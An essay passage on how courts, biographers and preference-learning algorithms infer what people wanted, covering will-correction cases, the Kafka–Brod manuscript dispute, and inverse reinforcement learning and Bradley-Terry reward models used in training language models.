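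Marley's lawyer argued that, on this approach, the court could read Alfred's will as if it contained the text of Maureen's. Some contract cases supported him. In them, another judge, Lord Hoffmann, had put no limit on the "red ink" a court may use to correct a document, as long as it is clear both that the wording has gone wrong and what a reasonable person would take it to mean. Sir Richard Buxton had replied in an article that Hoffmann's view was inconsistent with established principles. If Hoffmann was right, there is almost no difference between interpreting a document and correcting it.

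Interpreting a will means finding the meaning it has always had, whereas rectification changes that meaning, so a court can refuse it or attach conditions, for example because someone has relied on the uncorrected version. A claimant also needs the court's permission to apply for rectification more than six months after the grant of probate. Lord Neuberger preferred not to settle the difficult question of interpretation, because the lower courts had not decided the case on that basis, the lawyers had argued it only briefly, and he could reach the same result by rectification. Section 21 made no difference, because it allowed the court to use evidence of Alfred's intention only to interpret his words, not to replace them.

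The lawyer also suggested deleting enough phrases to leave a short will in Marley's favor. Lord Neuberger called this "almost a word game", since it gave the right result only because Maureen happened to die first.

Under section 20 of the 1982 Act, a court can rectify a will that fails to carry out the testator's intentions because of a clerical error or a failure to understand the testator's instructions. The solicitor had understood Alfred's instructions, so Marley had to show a clerical error. Earlier judges had used the phrase when someone wrote words they did not mean to write or left out words they meant to include. Lord Neuberger widened it to cover mistakes in routine office work, such as putting a document in the wrong envelope. If the solicitor had pasted Maureen's text into Alfred's will, everyone would have called the error clerical, and it would be arbitrary to treat handing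 over the wrong document differently. Marley won, and the court ordered that the typed text of Maureen's will replace the text in Alfred's.

The judges only had to decide what Alfred meant his will to do, not why the couple preferred Marley to their own sons. The solicitor had drafted a will on Alfred's instructions, which Maureen signed by mistake, and it recorded his intentions almost perfectly. The case is therefore a poor test of how well courts infer intentions from weaker evidence.

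Section 20 still doesn't cover cases where a drafter deliberately chooses a phrase but misunderstands its legal effect. The Law Commission objects that the outcome then depends on the drafter's state of mind instead of the testator's, and in May 2025 it recommended that courts be able to correct these mistakes too. Rose (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills*, that the government had not yet formally responded, although the justice minister, Sarah Sackman, said work was "actively progressing".

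### Two wills with the same gap

An omission is harder to deal with than a swap, because the testator may have meant to leave the thing out or may never have thought about it. In *Estate of Barnes* (1965), the Supreme Court of California considered a will that a lawyer had drawn up for Myrtle Barnes in 1949. She left everything to her husband, Carlton, or to her nephew Robert Henderson if she and Carlton died together or within two weeks of each other. She disinherited all her other relatives. Carlton died more than five years before she did, and the will had no instruction for that.

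Henderson's mother testified that around the time of the will he visited Barnes three or four times a week, that Barnes often introduced him as her son, and that the other relatives did not visit. The mother was Barnes's sister and one of the heirs, so a ruling for Henderson would have cost her a share of the estate, though Henderson would have received all of it. The judges thought her testimony might explain why Barnes had chosen Henderson in case she and Carlton died together, leaving her no chance to choose again. It did not show what Barnes wanted if she had years to reconsider. She might have picked Henderson, forgiven some of the others, or chosen somebody new. For a court to choose on her behalf would be "forbidden conjecture", so the heirs took the estate.

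Irving Duke wrote his own will by hand in 1984. He left everything to his wife, Beatrice, apart from one dollar for his brother. If he and Beatrice died "at the same moment", half was to go to the City of Hope in memory of his sister Rose, and half to the Jewish National Fund, to plant trees in Israel in memory of his parents. He too disinherited everyone else. Beatrice died in 2002 and Duke in 2007, and again the will did not cover the wife dying first. The two charities claimed the estate, and so did Robert and Seymour Radin, Rose's sons and Duke's closest surviving heirs.

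The lower courts followed *Barnes* and refused to consider the charities' evidence. The Court of Appeal did so reluctantly, finding it hard to imagine that Duke had made gifts in the names of people he loved but meant them to take effect only if he and Beatrice died at the same instant.

In 2015 all seven justices of the Supreme Court of California agreed to change the rule. A court may now reform even an unambiguous will if clear and convincing evidence establishes two things:

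1. The will contains a mistake in how the testator expressed their intention when they wrote it.
2. The testator had an actual and specific intention at that time, and the evidence establishes what it was.

Clear and convincing evidence is a stricter standard than the usual one in civil cases, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 65% chance (an invented figure) that Duke meant the charities to inherit whenever Beatrice could not. The charities would win under the usual standard, but under the stricter one they would probably lose, and the Radins would inherit everything. A court that only wanted to be right as often as possible would use the usual standard. The stricter one makes it harder to overturn a signed will with a false story, but it also makes some true stories fail.

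The court sent the case back so that the charities could try to prove their claim, and the second requirement could have been a serious obstacle. Duke was 72 when he wrote the will and Beatrice was 58, so he may have assumed that she would outlive him. That would explain the gap, but it would mean that he had no intention about what should happen if she died first. In that case the will contained no mistake, and his only error was not changing it later. He lived for five years after Beatrice's death without changing it. Perhaps he thought that it already covered his situation, which would support the charities, or perhaps he never looked at it again.

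The two-part test also excludes some sympathetic claims. The court gave the example of a testator who wants to support someone for life but leaves them too little money. The will records the amount the testator chose, so a judge would have to work out what the testator would have written if they had known it was too little. The court left open whether anyone could ask a judge to do that. Thelma Russell's friend Quinn might have had the same trouble, because Russell seems to have written exactly what she meant and mistakenly thought that a dog could inherit.

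### Strict rules or looser ones

The Radins defended strict rules, arguing that the testator is always dead by the time a court reads the will, that anyone may claim to be an intended beneficiary, that reformation bypasses the signing formalities, and that it would lead to more lawsuits. *My Will Be Done*, a law article, adds a stronger argument about testators who made no mistake. Under the old rule, a woman who disinherited her brother in clear words had a "safe harbor", because no court would listen to a claim that she had meant something else. If courts can reform clear wills, her brother can look for witnesses to support such a claim, and she can do nothing while alive to make certain that he will fail.

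But when a will contains an obvious mistake, strict rules can unjustly give the property to people the will-maker did not choose. The Supreme Court of California called this unjust enrichment. The Radins answered that nobody has a right to inherit, which is true, but it applies to them as much as to the charities. The court also observed that judges already correct trusts and deeds, sometimes after the donor has died, and hear witnesses about the contents of lost wills. Those witnesses are no more reliable than the ones in a case like Duke's. Strict rules are also hardest on people who write their own wills, since they are more likely to overlook a flaw and less likely to have a trust that a court could correct.

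Strict rules had not provided much certainty either. Langbein and Waggoner (1982), in *Reformation of Wills on the Ground of Mistake*, called it "axiomatic" that American courts do not correct wills, then discussed recent decisions in which courts had more or less done so. They argued that in two of these cases judges called an "utterly unambiguous" will ambiguous so that they could hear from the lawyers who had drafted it badly. A California court, for instance, found a hidden ambiguity in the words "my heirs" because the testator had told her lawyer to leave the money to her sister's children. Another California court refused to hear evidence that a drafter had forgotten a gift to the testator's spouse, so a testator could not have predicted whether a judge would consider such evidence.

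The case for looser rules is better on certainty than it first appears, because an open rule with a high standard of proof is easier to predict than a strict rule that judges sometimes evade. The Law Commission wants English courts to be able to accept an improperly signed document, or even a video, as a will if the person's intentions were clear and had not changed by the time of death. It understands that similar powers in Canada, Australia and New Zealand have not caused a disproportionate increase in litigation. Fraud is much harder to assess. Nobody can count the cases in which a judge believed a false story about a testator, because the person most likely to expose it was dead. Looser rules also weaken the safe harbor, and a high standard of proof only reduces that loss.

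### A garden in Brooklyn

New York's courts still start from the plain-meaning rule. *Matter of Pearce*, decided by the Appellate Division, Second Department, in February 2026, shows how the rule works in an ordinary case. Claire Pearce, who died in 2019, left her daughter, Holly, whatever was her "primary residence" when she died. Holly and her brother, Michael, were to share everything else equally. Pearce lived in a brownstone on 6th Avenue in Brooklyn and also owned the lot next to it, on Park Place, which had a garden, a path and a parking pad. Michael argued that the lot was a separate property with its own tax number, so half of it was his.

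The judges accepted that "primary residence" looks clear, and quoted a dictionary that defines it as the place where a person lives most of the time. But that definition doesn't settle whether someone who lives in a house also lives in the garden next door, so they found a latent ambiguity and looked at how Pearce had used the land. She had always treated the house and the lot as one property, and Michael offered nothing that would have justified a trial, so Holly got both the house and the lot. The court also ordered Michael to pay the costs of the appeal and approved paying Holly's legal fees from the part of the estate she shared with him.

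Such a case is manageable largely because of how the law frames it. The judges had to decide what two words covered, and the way Pearce used a garden is good evidence about that. They didn't have to decide whether she loved Holly more than Michael, or why she wanted Holly to have the house.

A court also asks what the testator intended when she made the will, so it doesn't have to choose between her earlier and later views, as a biographer of Myrtle Barnes might have to choose between those she held in 1949 and in 1962. Property is a partial exception. Under the Law Commission's draft *Wills Bill* (2025), a judge would read references to property as if the testator had made the will just before she died, so a gift of "all my shares" would normally include shares she bought after signing it.

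Opposing parties also help courts catch mistakes. Michael had good reason to point out the separate tax numbers, and Holly to show how their mother used the lot. Biographers rarely face an opponent with a financial interest in finding their mistakes. This protection is uneven, though, because the two sides may not be equally able to make their case. In the appeal, Michael represented himself while Holly had a law firm, and neither was there to speak for their mother.

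Finally, somebody has to prove their claim, and if nobody can, the intestacy rules decide who inherits. This default is a little like the prior in the probability formula, because the court falls back on it when the evidence is too weak, but it can also apply when the evidence is strong. Barnes and Duke both wrote that they disinherited their heirs, but under California law such a clause can't stop the heirs from taking whatever the will fails to give away. Since the *Duke* decision, a judge can at least count the clause as evidence when someone asks to have a will reformed.

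For the same reason, a court's division of an estate can be very misleading evidence of what the dead person cared about. A biographer who found only the final order in Thelma Russell's case might well conclude that she was equally fond of her friend and her niece, because they received equal shares of the residue.

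## Kafka's instructions to burn his papers, and the dispute over Brod's will

Franz Kafka died of tuberculosis in June 1924, aged 40, without a formal will. His parents put his closest friend, the writer Max Brod, in charge of his manuscripts. Brod found two notes in Kafka's desk in which Kafka told him to burn them. He began publishing them instead, and *The Trial* came out in 1925. No court ever had to decide what Kafka wanted done with his papers, but Israeli judges had to interpret Brod's wishes after he died in Tel Aviv in 1968, leaving a will and some letters about gifts.

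### The two notes

Brod printed both notes in an afterword to *The Trial*, which Project Gutenberg has in the original German. In the one written in ink, Kafka asked Brod to burn, unread, all the diaries, manuscripts, letters and drawings he left behind. He also asked Brod to burn any of his papers that Brod already had, and to ask other people for the ones they had.

Kafka wrote the longer note in pencil, when he thought he might soon die of pneumonia. He listed five books and the story "A Hunger Artist" as the only works that counted. A few copies of his first book, *Meditation*, could survive, because he didn't want to put anyone to the trouble of pulping them. He didn't want even the listed works reprinted, and said that if they were lost altogether it would match his "real wish", but he wouldn't stop anyone who wanted to keep them. Brod was to burn everything else, preferably without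 reading it, although Kafka allowed him to look.

Brod thought the yellowed pencil note was older than the ink note. Koch (2026), in *Aufbewahrt und nicht verbrannt*, dates the pencil note to 29 November 1922, which would make it the later one, since Brod remembered seeing the ink note in 1921. The order matters because people usually treat a person's last instruction as the one that counts. Cohen (2015), in *The Betrayed(?) Wills of Kafka and Brod*, points out that if Kafka wrote the ink note last, the pencil note's list of works worth keeping no longer applied.

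The two friends had exchanged such requests for years. In December 1916 Brod asked Kafka to burn three packets of papers unopened if he died, insisting he was serious. According to Koch, Kafka replied that he would note the request but not carry it out, and that he had long carried a card in his wallet with a similar request to Brod. Brod recalled telling Kafka in 1921 that he had made a will asking Kafka to destroy some of his papers. Kafka showed him the outside of the ink note and said that his own will would be very simple, a request to burn everything. Brod answered that he would refuse if Kafka seriously meant to ask this. Brod wrote that they were talking in their usual joking tone, but that each assumed the other was partly serious.

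Kafka also destroyed some manuscripts himself. Brod found ten large notebooks with only their covers left, and heard from someone he trusted that Kafka had burned several writing pads. Literary Hub, in an extract from Benjamin Balint's book *Kafka's Last Trial*, quotes Dora Diamant, who lived with Kafka near the end of his life, as saying that she burned papers in front of him because he wished it. But Koch reports that she also claimed Kafka had made her burn everything he wrote in Berlin, and later admitted to Brod that this was an excuse for keeping manuscripts she could not bear to part with. The Gestapo took them in 1933. She may still have burned something, but the empty notebooks are much better evidence that Kafka destroyed his own work.

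### Brod's defence

Brod's main argument was that Kafka knew, after their conversation in 1921, that Brod would refuse to burn the papers. If Kafka had been completely serious, Brod wrote, he would have had to appoint another executor.

Brod added several supporting reasons. Kafka had himself ignored the pencil note by letting a newspaper reprint parts of *Meditation* and by giving a publisher three more stories to go with "A Hunger Artist". He wrote both notes when his self-criticism was at its worst, but his last year was unexpectedly happy. Brod had used persuasion or cunning to extract nearly everything Kafka published, and Kafka was fairly content with the results. Kafka's death also removed some of his reasons for not publishing, such as the fear that it would disturb his next piece of work.

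These reasons vary a lot in strength. The newspaper reprint contradicts the pencil note, but the three stories don't, because a writer can publish what he has finished and still want the rest burned. Kafka's happy last year might have changed his mind, but he never withdrew the notes. He spent much of that year away from Prague, so he may not have thought about them.

### What Kafka would have done if he meant it

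Brod's argument works only if a Kafka who meant the notes literally would have acted differently. He might, for example, have burned everything himself. In an essay in The New York Review of Books, the Czech novelist Milan Kundera explained why Kafka might not have done so even if he meant the notes literally. Kafka's letters were in other people's hands, his diaries and drafts were useful to him as long as he could write, and when he was dying, he was in a sanatorium, far from his desk. This is convincing about the diaries but less so about *The Trial*, because Brod had taken that manuscript home in June 1920 and Kafka had stopped working on it.

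Kafka could also have asked his parents, his sisters or Diamant to burn the papers in his desk, although Kundera thought he had only one friend left to rely on. But none of them could have burned *The Trial* or *The Castle* without Brod's help. Brod had both manuscripts, having taken *The Castle* in 1923, and wrote that he had rescued the novels from Kafka's anger in time. Kafka therefore needed Brod's cooperation whoever he appointed, so his choice of Brod is weaker evidence than Brod claimed.

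Kafka had studied law and could have written a formal will. Cohen thinks his private notes put Brod under a moral obligation, not a legal one, and she doubts that someone who never sends a letter wants the recipient to obey it. But people often leave instructions about their death in a desk, where they expect someone to find them. A formal will also could not have covered manuscripts Kafka had already given away or letters that belonged to their recipients.

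Some invented numbers illustrate how close the question is. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Kafka would have left the job to Brod if he wanted everything burned, and a 90% chance if he wanted to be overruled. Choosing Brod then triples the odds that he wanted to be overruled. But in the pencil note, Kafka named the women who had his letters and reminded Brod about some notebooks, and if Koch's date is right, he wrote it after Brod had refused. Suppose there is a 50% chance that he would have done this if he wanted everything burned, but only a 10% chance if he wanted to be overruled. Starting from even odds, the two facts together favor the literal reading by five to three. Raising the 10% to 20% instead favors the reading that he wanted to be overruled, by six to five.

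### Kundera's case against Brod

Kundera also asked why Kafka would have expected a refusal to be final. Brod was asking Kafka to destroy papers too, so Kafka might well have thought this a normal service between friends. Kundera used the pencil note to argue that Kafka never wanted all his work destroyed, only his private papers, such as letters and diaries, and the stories and novels he considered failures. Kafka was correcting the proofs of a new book on his deathbed, which is hard to explain if he wanted all his work to disappear.

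Kundera was right that Kafka judged some of his works better than others. But Kundera also claimed that Kafka was choosing which works should survive and "could be reprinted". He quoted Kafka's list without the sentences after it, in which Kafka denied wanting those works to survive or be reprinted. Kafka thought a few of his books were good and would have been happy for them to disappear, which is an odder position than either Brod or Kundera allowed.

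Kundera's complaint is strongest on the private papers. In both notes Kafka included letters among the papers to be burned, and most of Brod's arguments concern the fiction. Brod carried out one part of the instructions by asking the women Kafka had named for the papers they held. Milena Pollak, who had been close to Kafka, gave Brod the diaries and the manuscript of the novel later called *Amerika*, and he published both.

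### A wish that may not have existed

Kafka may not have had a definite wish, though Brod and Kundera assumed he did. Balint describes him as "beset by indecision" even about renouncing his work. In *Before the Law*, a review of Balint's book, Kindley (2018) suggests Kafka may not have known what he wanted, or may have wanted not to decide. Koch thinks Kafka probably didn't seriously expect Brod to burn anything, and wanted to be free of responsibility for his texts and their interpretation after his death. On Koch's account, writing the notes could have given Kafka what he wanted whether or not Brod obeyed.

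Ambivalence explains the evidence about the novels better than a single hidden wish does. In a letter that Brod quotes, Kafka asked what the point was of keeping such failures, and said he hoped to burn them on his next visit. But he left *The Trial* with Brod for the last four years of his life. He called his writing "scribbling", yet read it aloud to friends with a passion that Brod thought no actor could match. If Kafka wanted the novels both destroyed and saved, and never settled which mattered more, another letter from him would not resolve the question, because it would only show how he felt on the day he wrote it.

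Explaining Kafka's behaviour as ambivalence is risky, because ambivalence can fit almost any behaviour. The explanation should at least be supported by conflicting words or acts about the same papers. There is such a conflict over the novels, but less clearly over the letters. Kafka asked in both notes for his letters to be burned, and Brod's evidence that he enjoyed seeing his work in print concerns his books. So it is reasonable to think that Kafka had no settled wish about *The Trial* and still wanted his letters destroyed.

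### What Brod left to Esther Hoffe

Brod took Kafka's manuscripts to Palestine in 1939. Most belonged to Kafka's heirs and went to the Bodleian Library in Oxford in 1961. The later lawsuits were about the manuscripts Kafka had given to Brod, along with Brod's own papers.

After his wife died in 1942, Brod depended on Esther Hoffe, another refugee, who worked as his secretary without a salary. In April 1952 he wrote to her that he had given her all his Kafka manuscripts and letters in 1945, and he listed them to avoid confusion. Koch thinks Brod probably gave her the papers because he had little money and could not pay her.

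Cohen explains that Brod's 1961 will left Hoffe his property and his literary estate. After her death, the literary estate was to go to the library of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, the Tel Aviv municipal library, or another public archive in Israel or abroad, unless she had arranged something else in her lifetime. If the gift letters had already given her the Kafka manuscripts, they weren't part of Brod's literary estate, so this instruction did not cover them.

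In 1973 the state of Israel tried to stop Hoffe from selling the manuscripts. A judge ruled the following year that she could treat them and Brod's estate as her own during her lifetime. In 1988 she auctioned the manuscript of *The Trial*, which the German Literature Archive in Marbach bought for £1 million. She had given her two daughters the remaining manuscripts in a 1970 letter. When she died in 2007, the state challenged her will.

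### How the Israeli courts read Brod

In October 2012 Judge Talia Koppelman-Pardo of the Tel Aviv Family Court ruled against Hoffe's daughters. Under the law in force when Brod gave Hoffe the manuscripts, the gift was complete only once he handed them over, and he had kept them under his own control. Hoffe's gift to her daughters failed for a similar reason. The manuscripts therefore still belonged to Brod's estate and had to go to a public institution. The judge chose the Hebrew University's library, now the National Library of Israel, because Brod had named it first.

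The judge didn't need to find that Brod had changed his mind about the gift. The rule that a gift must be handed over has much the same purpose as the signing rules for wills, since people sometimes promise gifts and don't follow through. But it can also defeat a gift that the giver clearly meant, and Brod had put this one in writing. Koch suspects that Brod and Hoffe had agreed he would still appear to be the owner while he lived. If so, he kept control because of that agreement, not because he had doubts about the gift. The choice of library also rested on thin evidence, because the first option named in a list of alternatives isn't necessarily the preferred one.

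The Tel Aviv District Court upheld the decision on 29 June 2015, as DW's *Kafka's legacy* (2015) reported. *After Court Ruling, Kafka Papers Go to Israeli National Library* (Niran, 2015) reports that the judges found Hoffe had acted illegally both in leaving the collection to her daughters and in selling parts of it, although the 1974 ruling had let her treat the manuscripts as her own. The Supreme Court ended the case in August 2016, again in the library's favor. Brooklyn Law School quotes the court's view that Brod "did not want his property to be sold at the best price" but wanted a suitable literary and cultural institution to have it. That is a fair inference from the will. But the sale of *The Trial* made Hoffe a lot of money and also met the wish the court described, because the manuscript went to Marbach, a public archive abroad and one of the kinds of place Brod had listed. The auction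 could easily have ended with a private buyer instead.

Hoffe's daughters argued that Brod had given their mother the papers to dispose of as she liked. The 1952 letter supports this claim well for the Kafka manuscripts, but not for Brod's own papers, which it did not cover. Eva Hoffe told Balint that "they mixed Kafka into Brod's estate" to take everything from her. Cohen, who wrote before the appeals ended, also thought the 2012 decision contradicted both Brod's letters and the 1974 ruling.

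The library's lawyers also produced a letter, according to the philosopher Judith Butler in a 2011 London Review of Books article. In it, Brod accused Hoffe of disrespecting him and said he would rather leave the material to someone who thought him important. Butler doubted that the letter could override his will, because he did not say who that would be. It may show only that he was angry when he wrote it.

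Kindley wonders whether Brod, like Kafka, wanted to be disobeyed, since Brod could have given the papers to the National Library himself. A simpler possibility is that Brod wanted Hoffe to benefit from the papers while she lived and expected a library to get whatever was left. That would explain both the gift and the will, but it doesn't settle who should have owned the Kafka manuscripts after her.

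### What the author wanted and what ought to be done

At the end of his afterword, Brod admitted that none of his arguments about Kafka's wishes had decided the matter. He believed the papers contained Kafka's best writing, and said he would have published them for that reason alone, even if he had found no objection to the notes. This admission weakens his testimony about Kafka because it shows that he had a strong motive to find that his friend secretly agreed with him. He is also the only witness to the conversation on which he relied most.

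In a part of the essay that Abrahám reprints in *Kundera in Slovak*, Kundera concedes that he would not have found the strength to carry out all of Kafka's instructions either, because of the three novels. His model was a scene in *Don Quixote* in which a dead poet has asked for his poems to be burned. A stranger at the funeral grabs a few pages, and the poet's friend lets him keep them out of courtesy but insists on burning the rest. For Kundera, the friend breaks the dead man's wish while accepting that it binds him, whereas Brod explained the wish away.

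Cohen finds this too convenient, and compares Kundera to a wrongdoer who buys forgiveness by admitting guilt. Brenkman, in *Kafka*, likens the condemnation of Brod to the view that it is wrong to lie even to save a life. Both replies have force on the question of whether Brod should have published *The Trial*. But Kundera's distinction still helps anyone trying to work out what Kafka wanted, because it allows an executor to say "he asked me to burn it, and I refused" without pretending that Kafka agreed. Brod came close to saying this when he printed the notes. Kundera criticized him for printing them too, and saw it as part of building a legend, but if Brod hadn't printed them, nobody could have checked his reading.

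The Israeli case also mixed the two questions. The state argued that such important literary papers belong in a public archive, and Kindley reports that the Supreme Court accepted that they were cultural assets. That argument would favor the library whatever Brod had wanted. But the court's sentence about the best price is a claim about Brod, and his letters to Hoffe are evidence against it, at least for the Kafka manuscripts.

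## How preference-learning algorithms infer values

Max Brod and his critics argued about how Franz Kafka would have behaved if he had really wanted his papers burned. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same kind of reasoning in numerical form to infer a reward function from someone's choices.

### What goes in and what comes out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell defined the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. According to Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), the inputs in his definition are measurements of what an agent did over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it could perceive, and a model of its environment. The model usually lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action taken in one situation leads to another.

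The algorithm then searches over reward functions. In the simplest version, a reward function is a list with one number for each situation, so in a world with a thousand situations the search covers every possible list of a thousand numbers. For any list, a computer can work out the best policy, which specifies what to do in each situation, and compare it with what the agent did. The output is either a single reward function or a probability for each of many.

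Ramachandran and Amir prefer to infer a reward function, although copying the behaviour would be simpler, because a reward function remains useful when the environment changes. For example, a driver turns left at the church every morning until roadworks block the turning. An observer who knows that she is going to the station and hates traffic can make a good guess at what she will do instead, but one who has only seen her turn left can't.

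Russell and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for the task in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the agent always acted optimally, and found that many reward functions could explain the same behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme example of a reward function that assigns zero to every outcome. Every policy is then equally good, so this function fits any record. Ng and Russell proposed picking the reward function that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. That rules out the all-zero function, but there is no reason to think that a person's real values are the ones that make her choices look most decisive.

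### A formula for imperfect choice

People make mistakes, so later algorithms needed a rule that allows for them. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply to many kinds of human behaviour:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × reward of a)

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. The algorithm calculates this quantity for every available option and divides each result by the total to get probabilities.

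The number β (beta) sets how closely choices follow rewards. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, a β of zero means the person chooses completely at random, and as β rises towards infinity she always takes the best option. Researchers call β the "rationality parameter", but the name can mislead, because a low β may mean either that she was careless or that she cared about something the reward function leaves out.

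In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce used an argument for the exponential that *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) builds on. Suppose that the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference between their rewards, not on what else is available, and that better options are always likelier to be chosen. For any three options A, B and C, the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. The reward difference between A and C, however, is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. Only an exponential can turn those sums into products.

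Pitis offers this as a rule for how an artificial agent should choose, but people don't always follow it. Erna, the polite dinner guest who takes an apple only when the bowl also holds an orange, breaks the rule's main condition because the orange changes her odds of choosing an apple over nothing. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if an IRL model can't explain behaviour even when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from that behaviour.

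### A donor and a concert hall

In an invented example of this inference, a donor chooses three times between funding a concert hall and a sports centre, and picks the concert hall each time.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, equally probable at the start. If the donor values music, the concert hall has a reward of 1 and the sports centre 0. If she is indifferent, both have a reward of 0. Let β be 2. The chance that a music lover picks the concert hall is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), which is about 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. For an indifferent donor it is 0.5.

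A music lover would therefore pick the concert hall three times in a row with probability 0.88³, or about 0.68, and an indifferent donor would do so with probability 0.5³, or 0.125. Bayesian IRL combines these figures with the equal priors, so the probability that she values music is 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.125), or about 0.85.

The programmer chose β, and the choice can matter a lot. Raising it to 5 moves the answer only from 0.85 to 0.89. But suppose the donor had picked the sports centre once and the concert hall twice. The probability that she values music would then be about 0.43 with β at 2, but about 0.05 with β at 5, because someone who reliably acts on a love of music would hardly ever pick the sports centre. Three gifts are far too few to show which β is right for her.

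A third hypothesis is that the donor values her reputation. Concert halls put donors' names on the wall, so this hypothesis also gives the concert hall a reward of 1 and predicts her three picks with the same probability as the music hypothesis. With equal priors for all three hypotheses, the probability that she values music drops from 0.85 to about 0.46, although she has done nothing new.

An anonymous gift can show whether the donor values music or reputation, whereas more gifts of the same kind can't, since both hypotheses predict them equally well. Suppose she again chooses between the two causes, this time anonymously, and picks the concert hall. A music lover would do this with probability 0.88, but someone who only wants a reputation would do it with probability 0.5, since she gains nothing from either choice. The probability that the donor values music therefore rises to about 0.60.

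| Hypothesis | At the start | After three public gifts | After one anonymous gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values music | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Values reputation | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Indifferent | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Four anonymous gifts to music would make it nearly ten times as probable that the donor values music as that the donor values reputation. Biographers use the same reasoning when they look for an act that a rival explanation would not predict, such as John Stuart Mill's move to be near his wife's grave. Unlike the algorithm, a biographer can think of a new explanation halfway through. If the programmer leaves reputation off the list, the algorithm will assign music a probability of 0.85 after three public gifts, and further public gifts will only raise that probability.

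The figure of 0.88 also depends on which options are offered. If the city adds a second concert hall almost identical to the first, the formula cuts a music lover's chance of funding the sports centre from 12% to 6%. The second hall gives her no new reason to avoid the sports centre, and a real donor would probably divide her interest between the two halls. Pitis accepts that the model fails in this way when options are similar.

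### Longer records

The donor's choices are separate, but most actions matter partly because of what they lead to. Ramachandran and Amir therefore replaced an action's immediate reward with the total reward expected from it if the agent acts well afterwards. This makes the inference harder. In their example, an agent keeps returning to one situation, where chance may keep it or move it to one of two others. The agent may value that situation or be hoping to reach one of the others. Similarly, someone who goes to the same café every day might like the coffee or the people she sometimes meets there.

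No computer can check every possible reward function, so the algorithm takes a sample:

1. It starts with a random reward function and works out the best policy for it.
2. It makes a small change to one of the numbers and recalculates how well the new function fits the record and the prior.
3. It moves to the new function if the fit is better, and sometimes even if the fit is worse.
4. It repeats this many times, then averages the functions it has visited.

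Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on simulated worlds with 10 to 1,000 situations, and its estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. The agents were also simulated, and they chose fairly well. The method assumes that the agent isn't experimenting and that its policy stays the same. Both are strong assumptions to make about a person whose letters span forty years.

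*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops part of that assumption. It models a person who starts with a poor idea of what she will find rewarding and gradually forms a more accurate one. That would suit a student who tries several subjects before settling on mineralogy. The model still assumes that what she would find rewarding was fixed from the start, so it does not describe someone whose values changed.

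Recent work also shows that a good fit proves little about a person's values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) first uses ordinary pattern-matching to estimate how often a person takes each action in each situation. It then shows that the logarithm of these probabilities is a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly. For the donor, the logarithms of 0.88 and 0.12 are about −0.13 and −2.13. Their difference, 2, equals the difference in reward multiplied by β. Anyone who can predict how often she makes each choice can calculate these numbers without knowing whether she cares about music or reputation.

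To select a particular reward function, the method needs an extra rule, for example that doing nothing is always worth zero. Any reward function that fits the evidence is enough for comparing policies in the same environment, but predictions about a changed environment require the right one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) say in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most methods nevertheless pick one candidate arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the course of action whose worst result, across all the candidates consistent with the evidence, is least bad. This is sensible if the goal is to act on someone's behalf, but it doesn't reveal which candidate is true.

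### Learning from comparisons

IRL traditionally uses demonstrations of a task. Jeon and colleagues argue that many other acts are also choices that reveal rewards, including correcting a robot's arm, switching the robot off, giving it an instruction, or lining up shoes by the door. It can be hard to know what the person chose from. The alternative to switching a robot off is leaving it running, but the alternatives to a letter are all the other letters the person might have written, and the interpreter has to guess which ones she considered.

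Showing a person two things and asking which she prefers avoids this difficulty. The standard formula for such data is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which every item has a score:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of i − score of j)))

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that this is the Boltzmann model for a choice between two options. If one item scores 2 and the other 0, the first should win 88% of the time, as the concert hall did. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 100 would give the same prediction. A score therefore measures only how an item compares with others, not whether it is good.

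The algorithm chooses the scores that make the total penalty across all comparisons as small as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the algorithm gave to the item the person chose. If it gave an item a probability of 0.88, the penalty is about 0.13 if the person chose that item and about 2.13 if they chose the other. Unlike Bayesian IRL, this method normally produces one best-fitting set of scores, with no indication of how many others fit almost as well.

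A single score per item also can't represent circular preferences. Someone might prefer a concert hall to a museum, a museum to a library, and a library to a concert hall, perhaps because she judges each pair by a different standard. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this limitation as a reason to look for methods that don't use scores.

### Training language models from comparisons

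Developers use the Bradley-Terry model to train language models from human feedback. Lambert describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. OpenAI first trained the model on examples of good answers, then had people rank between four and nine of its answers to the same prompt. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs. OpenAI used the rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second language model that scores an answer to a prompt with a single number. Finally, OpenAI trained the original model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

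Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat this as a form of IRL, because no outside rule determines which answer is best and the reward has to come from human data. Lambert agrees that the two are closely related, but says people often consider them separate fields because they work so differently in practice. For inferring values, the main difference is that a reward model usually combines judgements from many people, so it does not describe any one of them.

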